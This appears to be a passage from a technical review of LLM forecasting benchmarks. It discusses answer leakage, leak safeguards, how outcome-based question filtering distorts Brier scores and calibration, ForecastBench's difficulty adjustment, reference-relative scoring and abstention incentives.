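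Late reporting can leak the answer even when every date is correct. Suppose a company wins a contract on March 1 and a newspaper first mentions it on April 20. A model that writes questions from the newspaper might ask who will win the contract by April 20. If the information cutoff is one month before that date, forecasters can read anything published up to March 20, including trade magazines that named the winner weeks before the newspaper did.

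Chandak and colleagues searched for earlier resolution dates for their test set but not for their training data, because of the cost. They acknowledge that late reporting makes some questions easier, but argue that this shouldn't affect comparisons between models. It does affect any claim that the questions can be answered in advance, because articles that already report the outcome would improve forecasts without containing any advance evidence.

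### What the model remembers

A model can also learn the outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model, but the date is only approximate. When Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, its response was that it had no information about a meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. After they told it that its cutoff was November, its response correctly dated the meeting to November 15. They caution that newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit, so the model may have guessed the date.

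Researchers often test for this kind of leak by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can't determine whether a leak occurred. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so they could not have memorized the answers. Four models still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, with gaps of up to 0.061 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff, which helps them forecast events soon afterwards.

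They suggest looking for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. Another option they suggest is comparing the model with one whose training ended before the events. Using these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual comparison.

A faint memory can still distort a score. Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves the forecast some share $w$ of the way from an honest forecast to the true outcome. If the honest forecast would have had a squared error of $b_0$, the leak reduces the error by

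$$b_0\,w(2-w).$$

Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome ($w = 0.5$) removes 75% of the squared error. For example, if a model without leaked information would give a film an 80% chance of a large opening weekend and the film fails, the squared error is 0.64. A vague memory of bad news that lowers the forecast to 40% reduces the error to 0.16. If the film had succeeded, the error without a leak would have been only 0.04, leaving little for a leak to remove. Leaks therefore help most when the outcome was a surprise, which makes upsets look more foreseeable than they were. The same arithmetic applies when the leak comes from an article instead of the model's memory.

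Telling a model to ignore later knowledge is a weak defense. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models cannot reliably tell when they learned something. The paper's alternative splits a model's explanation into claims, checks the date of each, and makes the model redo the forecast if any claim depends on later information.

### What the safeguards cost

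Blocking leaks usually means losing some genuine evidence. OpenForesight gives forecasters only articles from at least a month before the recorded resolution date, while Forecast-Dojo leaves a gap of two days before the market closes. PROPHET discards only articles dated after the question resolved. Its summary table dates the latest article January 1, 2025, which would in practice leave a gap of up to 30 days, but Tao and colleagues don't mention a gap.

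In the merger example, the safeguards treat the two articles dated June 5 differently:

| Safeguard | Announcement on June 5 | Result on a page dated June 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-month gap | Lost | Blocked |
| Two-day gap | Kept | Gets through |
| Forecast-Dojo's content screen | Lost if the screen finds a leak, because the whole event goes | Caught if it is among the 15 articles the judge reads |
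| PROPHET's relevance rating | May be lost | Probably removed |
| Dating pages by when a crawler saved them | Kept if saved by June 18 | Blocked |

In this example, the one-month gap excludes the best genuine evidence. It can also miss a leak. If the rewritten profile had first appeared on May 1, it would have passed both gaps because its date was unchanged.

The reliability of a short gap depends on how a benchmark dates its articles. Ye and colleagues used these dates for the 18.8 million articles in Forecast-Dojo:

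| Date used | Share of articles | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date from the page's metadata | 58.6% | The website may have rewritten the page later |
| Modification date from the metadata | 28.3% | The website may not have updated the date |
| Time when the crawler saved the page | 13.1% | The article may have appeared earlier, so forecasters get it late |

Only the last of these guarantees that the saved text existed by the date attached to it. The other 87% of articles have dates supplied by websites. Most of those dates may well be accurate, and a crawler that visits news sites continuously will often save a page before anyone rewrites it, but Ye and colleagues report no error rate.

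Wang and colleagues instead date all their news pages by when the crawler saved them. They therefore don't need to check each page for later edits, but forecasters miss articles that the crawler saved late. Ye and colleagues could also date pages this way, because their source records when it saved each one.

Forecast-Dojo's content screen is a second check, but it can't catch leaks outside the judge's 15 articles. When the judge finds a leak, the benchmark drops the event, along with any genuine evidence about it. Dropping the event is stricter than deleting only the article that contains the leak, but it avoids a problem that Paleka and colleagues describe. Before the newspaper rewrote its profile, the page might have quoted analysts who expected the regulator to approve the merger. Deleting the page would remove that contrary evidence too, and the remaining articles would make a block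 look easier to foresee than it was.

PROPHET deletes individual articles, so it has this problem. The revised paper's rating prompt is more specific than a label of "most relevant", because it reserves the top rating of 6 for an article that "directly reveals the answer". But the rating model isn't given the article's date, so it may still remove an official announcement of what will happen. A later article that only hints at the result, such as one reporting that the companies have started looking for other partners, might get a 5 and stay.

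Combining several safeguards can make live search much less likely to leak answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combined a search engine's date filter, date limits on data sources, a block on websites that publish the official results, and a language model that removed leaks. A second model still found information from after the cutoff date in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If the errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 of these results has a 26% chance of seeing at least one that contains such information, although many of those would not reveal the outcome.

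### Do large gains show that little leaked?

Tao and colleagues argue that PROPHET contains very little leakage, citing how much its top-scored articles improve forecasts. If many answers had leaked, they write, the articles would repeat the answers without helping the models reason, and forecasts would improve less.

The argument doesn't hold for leaked articles, because a model doesn't need to reason well to get a good Brier score if an article states the result. Leaked pages improved the score by 0.136 in El Lahib and colleagues' test, more than the 0.0835 improvement from PROPHET's top-scored articles. If 61% of PROPHET's questions had leaks that improved the score by 0.136, the average improvement would be about 0.083, even if no article contained genuine evidence.

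PROPHET's article selection would also rank leaks highest. An article reporting that the regulator has blocked the merger would score close to the maximum of 1, because a block is certain if the report is true and ruled out if it is false. One leaked report that gets past the relevance filter is enough for a question to pass the test.

Large gains make it unlikely that the models had already memorized most of the outcomes, which would be a different kind of leak. But the gains don't show where the information in the articles came from.

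Results from ordinary search are better evidence that leaks in PROPHET are uncommon. A report of the outcome closely matches the question, so a search program should often rank it among the top 10 or 20 articles. If many questions had such reports, ordinary search would have improved forecasts substantially, but in the revised benchmark it often made them worse. The large gains from top-scored articles may instead have come mainly from using the true answer to choose the articles.

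## How does removing questions change measured accuracy?

Removing questions can change a forecaster's average score even though the forecasts stay the same. If the checker doesn't know the outcomes, removing questions still changes the mix, so the average rises or falls depending on how difficult the remaining questions are. The same happens if the checker knows the outcomes, but the checker can then also drop a question because its outcome was surprising, while keeping another with equally good evidence.

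### Removing the surprises

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions where the evidence supports a 70% probability of Yes, and 70 of them resolve Yes. The table gives the Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, of three forecasters who each repeat the same forecast:

| Forecast | All 100 questions | Only the 70 that resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.0025 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

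Over all 100 questions, the honest forecast of 70% does best. A check that keeps only questions where the evidence pointed to the outcome removes the 30 surprises, and the 70% forecast then does worst. The check also distorts measured calibration. Everything the first forecaster called 70% likely happened in the remaining questions, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks far too cautious.

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. This no longer holds if the outcome affects which questions count. Suppose a filter keeps every question that went the expected way but only a share $k$ of the surprises. If the expected outcome had probability $p$, its frequency among the remaining questions is

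$$p' = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}.$$

The best forecast on those questions is $p'$, which is higher than $p$ whenever the filter removes any surprises. With $p = 0.7$ and $k = 0.5$, $p'$ is about 0.82. In the example, the forecaster who says 95% starts to score better than the one who says 70% once the filter has removed 16 of the 30 surprises.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Deleting a question gives it a weight of zero, so deleting questions based on their outcomes has the same effect. Judging forecasters only on extreme events that occurred is one example, since someone who always predicts a disaster would do well. Sorting questions by the forecasts avoids this problem because it doesn't use the outcome.

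Outcome-aware checks can also reward underconfident forecasts. For example, among markets that stay at a well-calibrated 97%, Forecast-Dojo's uncertainty test keeps only those where the unlikely outcome happened. On these questions, a forecast of 97% gets a Brier score of 0.94, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Paleka and colleagues point out that incorrectly recorded answers cause a similar distortion. If 10% of answers are reversed at random, events with a 95% chance of happening appear to happen only 86% of the time, and 86% becomes the best forecast. Removing wrong answers is therefore useful, but researchers have to check every question for them. If they recheck only the questions that forecasters got wrong and drop any that seem doubtful, they will also remove genuine surprises.

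### Changing the mix of questions

An outcome-blind check doesn't change the fact that the honest forecast is best, but it can change the average Brier score a great deal. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores about 0.149. One who predicts the rare-event questions perfectly and states the base rate on the rest scores 0.125. Removing the rare-event questions would raise both scores to 0.25, a much larger change than the difference between the two forecasters.

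Keeping only questions whose answers are nearly certain from the available information lowers every forecaster's error, but it also makes overconfidence harder to detect. This table compares a forecaster who states the best probability with one who rounds it up to 100%. The last column gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

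| Best probability | Honest score | Score when always saying 100% | Difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | about 30 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 | about 125 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.0009 | about 1,000 |

If only the 97% questions remain, a benchmark with a few hundred of them would probably not distinguish the two forecasters. Calibration is also hardest to fake in the middle of the range. On nearly certain questions, a forecaster who knows only which outcome is likelier can say 97% every time and look well calibrated. When the right probabilities range from 30% to 80%, the forecaster has to tell weak evidence from strong to look well calibrated. Wang and colleagues also warn that a forecaster can get a good Brier score by separating Yes from No events well while still being overconfident.

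### Scores on kept and removed questions

The direct way to measure a filter's effect is to score the same models on the questions it keeps and the questions it removes. Few studies do this. The fullest comparison is in the first version of PROPHET, where Tao and colleagues scored three models on the 99 questions they kept and the 53 they set apart. Averaging the two sets in proportion to their size gives scores for the unfiltered benchmark (Brier score multiplied by 100):

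| Model | Articles | All 152 questions | 99 kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o | Simple search | 21.8 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o | Rated search | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simple search | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rated search | 24.6 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Simple search | 22.6 | 22.2 |
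| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Rated search | 22.0 | 19.8 |

Without articles, the kept questions were no easier than the full set, and were slightly harder for two models. With articles, filtering improved every score, so it made the news look more useful. Gemini gained 1.8 points from rated search on all the questions, but 5.6 on the kept ones.

Removing questions also reverses two comparisons. With rated search, GPT-4o scores better than Gemini on the full set of 152 questions but slightly worse on the kept set. Claude scores better with simple search than with rated search on the full set, but worse on the kept set. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but someone choosing a model or a search method would have drawn different conclusions from the two sets.

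PROPHET's score uses the true answer, so some of the extra gain from news may come from removing questions with unexpected outcomes. To measure the effect of a filter that doesn't use the outcome, researchers would have to score models on both the questions it keeps and the questions it removes.

### Comparing scores from different benchmarks

Scores from benchmarks that filter questions differently are not comparable, even if they use the same scale. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that market prices on the day forecasts were due scored 0.077 on 3,175 resolved market questions from ForecastBench. The market scored 0.134 on the 126 Polymarket questions that Chai and colleagues used, and 0.232 on the questions that Afifi and colleagues chose, which had prices between 30% and 70%. Traders did not necessarily forecast any worse on the last set, because about half of ForecastBench's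 market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and Afifi and colleagues excluded all such questions.

The ranking of models can also change. Chai and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same search tools on two sets of questions. GPT-5.5 did better on 229 ForecastBench questions (0.184 compared with 0.199, where lower is better), but DeepSeek did better on the Polymarket questions (0.153 compared with 0.205).

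A comparison across papers is even less reliable. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.152 for the older GPT-5.1 on a different set of ForecastBench questions, which seems much better than GPT-5.5's 0.184. But GPT-5.1 used a different search service, and its score gives the 243 market questions the same total weight as the 1,344 questions generated from data series.

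*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores on its main question set to differences between questions, and 0.5% to differences between the seven models it tested. The paper acknowledges that seven models are too few to estimate the second figure well. Differences between questions largely cancel out when every model answers the same ones, but not when two models answer different sets, so a small change in the questions can then outweigh a real difference in skill.

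### What survives when most questions are removed

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) removed far more questions than most benchmark builders do. They collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, covering January to July 2025. They dropped markets with little trading, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the rest into six topics and discard any that fit none, which left about 700. A second pass removed personal and trivial questions, leaving 392. They scored four models on 150 of these, 25 per topic.

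These filters removed questions such as "Daily coinflip", but they did not test whether evidence was available. A question about whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13 survived, although research can add little to what the current price and usual volatility already indicate. Karkar and Chopra did not score the removed questions, so their results can't show how the filtering changed accuracy. They do show how much accuracy varies among the questions that remain. The table averages the four models, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts from before each question's creation:

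| Topic | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| All topics | 64% | 62% |

News made little difference overall. But it would have seemed to raise accuracy by about 10 points if a benchmark had kept only sports and finance questions, and to lower it by 12 if it had kept only entertainment and technology. With 25 questions per topic, the margin of error on one model's accuracy is up to about 20 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The gap between geopolitics and finance is harder to attribute to chance, but it may partly reflect how often each kind of question resolves No.

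The paper also reports Brier scores, but some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 chose the correct answer on 88% of the geopolitics questions, yet its Brier score without news was 0.40. If its probabilities agreed with its answers, the worst possible score would be $0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$. The prompt asked for Yes or No and a level of confidence in that answer, so the researchers may have treated a confident No as a high probability of Yes.

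If a model becomes less accurate after reading news, that doesn't show the question was unanswerable either. One question asked whether applications for MATS, an academic program, would open in March. Without news, a model correctly answered Yes based on earlier years, but it changed its answer to No after reading about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. On another question, a model correctly forecast that US tariffs on China would stay at or below 150%, then changed its forecast after reading headlines that a rise was likely.

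### Labeling questions instead of deleting them

A benchmark can keep all its questions, label each by the strength of its evidence, and report a separate score for each level. Forecast-Dojo could do this easily, because its judge already rates the evidence from 0 to 3. Readers could then see whether research helps where the evidence is strong and whether models stay near the base rate where it is weak. They could also recalculate the result with a different threshold.

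The labels would still contain errors. Suppose research improves the Brier score by 0.10 on answerable questions and not at all on the rest. If the two labeled groups are equally large and 20% of the labels in each are wrong, the measured gains will be 0.08 and 0.02. Reporting both groups makes the errors partly visible, since a gain on questions labeled unanswerable is a reason to doubt the labels. However, each group has fewer questions than the full set, so its average is less precise.

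*Evolving with Open Worlds* reports results by group, but it groups questions by the systems' forecasts instead of by evidence. It averages the forecasts for each question and calls the question harder when that average is more evenly spread over the possible answers. It also groups questions by how much the systems disagree. These groupings are easy to produce and don't depend on the outcomes. However, a coin toss and a contested merger with a well-supported probability of 50% would both count as hard, although only the merger has evidence to find.

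### Scoring against a reference forecast

Another option is to subtract the score of a reference forecast on the same question. If the best probability is $p^*$, the forecaster says $q$ and the reference is $r$, the expected difference in Brier scores is

$$(q-p^*)^2 - (r-p^*)^2.$$

The unavoidable error $p^*(1-p^*)$ has canceled out. If a forecaster and a reference both give a fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads, the difference between them is zero, so the question no longer changes the total. Including it still makes an average over all the questions smaller.

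With the base rate as the reference, the difference measures how much the forecaster gained from specific evidence. In the merger example, someone who moves from the base rate of 10% to the best probability of 50% improves on the reference by 0.16 on average. This is close to what a test of research should measure, but a poorly chosen base rate will make ordinary background knowledge look like successful research.

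Comparing forecasts with a market price avoids that choice, but it measures whether the forecaster knows more than the traders. Chai and colleagues report the difference from the market for their Polymarket questions, and GPT-5.5, for example, was 0.071 worse. If the price already reflects all the public evidence, a forecaster who researches the question can at best match the market, even when the question is highly answerable. If traders have private information, a forecaster who interprets the public evidence very well will still do worse than the market.

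For questions without an active market, a crowd's median forecast can serve as the reference. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the crowd median's Brier score, so the result depends on how well that crowd forecasts.

Copying is also a problem if forecasters can see the reference. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A raw Brier score rewards this copying, while a score relative to the price shows that the model added almost nothing.

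The reference must also come from the same date as the forecast. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus found that this price scored 0.084, compared with 0.077 for the price on the due date. A forecaster who copied the older price would seem slightly worse than the market because of the delay.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

*ForecastBench* adds new questions every two weeks, so it has to compare forecasters who answered different ones. It does this by estimating how difficult each question was. Murphy gives the formula. If $b_i$ is a forecaster's Brier score on question $i$, $\gamma_i$ is that question's difficulty and $\bar{\gamma}$ is the average difficulty of a reference set, the adjusted score is

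$$a_i = b_i - \gamma_i + \bar{\gamma}.$$

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the average adjusted score $\bar{a}$ into an index where higher is better:

$$\text{Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\max(0, \bar{a})}\right).$$

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the due date. For questions generated from data series, such as stock prices or counts of riots, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. ForecastBench calculates an index for each kind of question and averages the two.

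For example, the superforecasters' raw Brier score on 57 market questions was 0.0830, while the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding this difference to the average difficulty in August 2026, 0.0769, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596, which corresponds to an index of 75.6.

This difficulty measure uses the true outcome, but unlike deleting surprises, it does not reward overconfidence. ForecastBench subtracts the same amount from everyone's score on a question, and no forecaster can change that amount. In the example with 100 questions, if the market price was 70%, the adjustment subtracts 0.21 from both averages, so the honest forecaster stays ahead by 0.06. But the adjustment can't correct for surprises that have already been deleted. On the 70 remaining questions, it subtracts 0.09 from both averages, and the forecaster who says 95% still scores better.

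The square root causes a smaller problem. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, first described the index as strictly proper and then corrected themselves. With a single question, the index rewards a forecast of 0% or 100%, but with as few as ten independent questions, the best-scoring forecast is close to what the forecaster believes. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions. The index takes the square root only after averaging, so it ranks forecasters on each kind of question exactly as the adjusted Brier score does.

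However, index values from different dates are not comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. Dominus traced the fall to a 36.9% rise in the average difficulty of the reference set.

There is good evidence that the adjustment works better than a raw average when forecasters answer different questions. In simulations by ForecastBench's developers, which Dominus summarizes, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. But the adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage or disadvantage relative to the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus checked this with 423,396 forecasts and found that forecasters did better relative to the market when its price was near 50% than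 when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference averaged 0.035, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the strongest entries, it was 0.013. A filter that removes uncertain questions would therefore change even the adjusted scores.

Comparisons are weaker when forecasters answer few or none of the same questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* criticizes the comparison between current AI systems and superforecasters for this reason. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but ForecastBench's own developer, the Forecasting Research Institute, also acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

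The main limitation for judging answerability is that a large market error, like any poor score, can have several causes. The adjustment corrects forecasters' scores for all of them without showing whether evidence was missing.

### Letting forecasters abstain

A benchmark could let forecasters skip unanswerable questions instead of asking a judge to find them. But if it averages the Brier score over only the questions they answer, they have an incentive to skip any question whose outcome is uncertain, even if there is useful evidence about it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average score of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is at most 0.5, should skip every question whose probability lies between $p$ and $1-p$, even when they know that probability exactly. Someone with an average of 0.09 should therefore answer only when the probability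 is below 10% or above 90%. They would skip the contested merger despite the valuable evidence about it, and answer a question about a rare event on which there is no specific news. This has the same effect as filtering for near-certainty, except that each forecaster ends up with a different set of questions.

A fixed penalty for each abstention doesn't solve this. If the penalty is 0.20, a forecaster should skip any question where their expected error is higher than that, which happens when their probability is between about 28% and 72%. The merger and the coin toss both fall in that range.

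ForecastBench discourages skipping by requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions and filling in a forecast of 50% for the rest. On a rare event, 50% scores much worse than the base rate. Filling in the base rate would be fairer, since a forecaster that skipped a question would then get the same score as one that knew only the base rate. But the score alone would not show whether the forecaster skipped the question because the evidence was missing or because it hadn't looked for it.

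A benchmark could instead require two probabilities for every question, the base rate before research and the forecast after it. A forecaster that gives 50% both times is reporting that it found nothing useful, while one that moves from 10% to 50% is reporting that it found evidence. The benchmark could then check, over many questions, whether scores improve more when forecasts move further from the base rate. This would test whether forecasters recognize when they lack evidence, without letting them choose which questions count, though it wouldn't detect evidence that none of them found.
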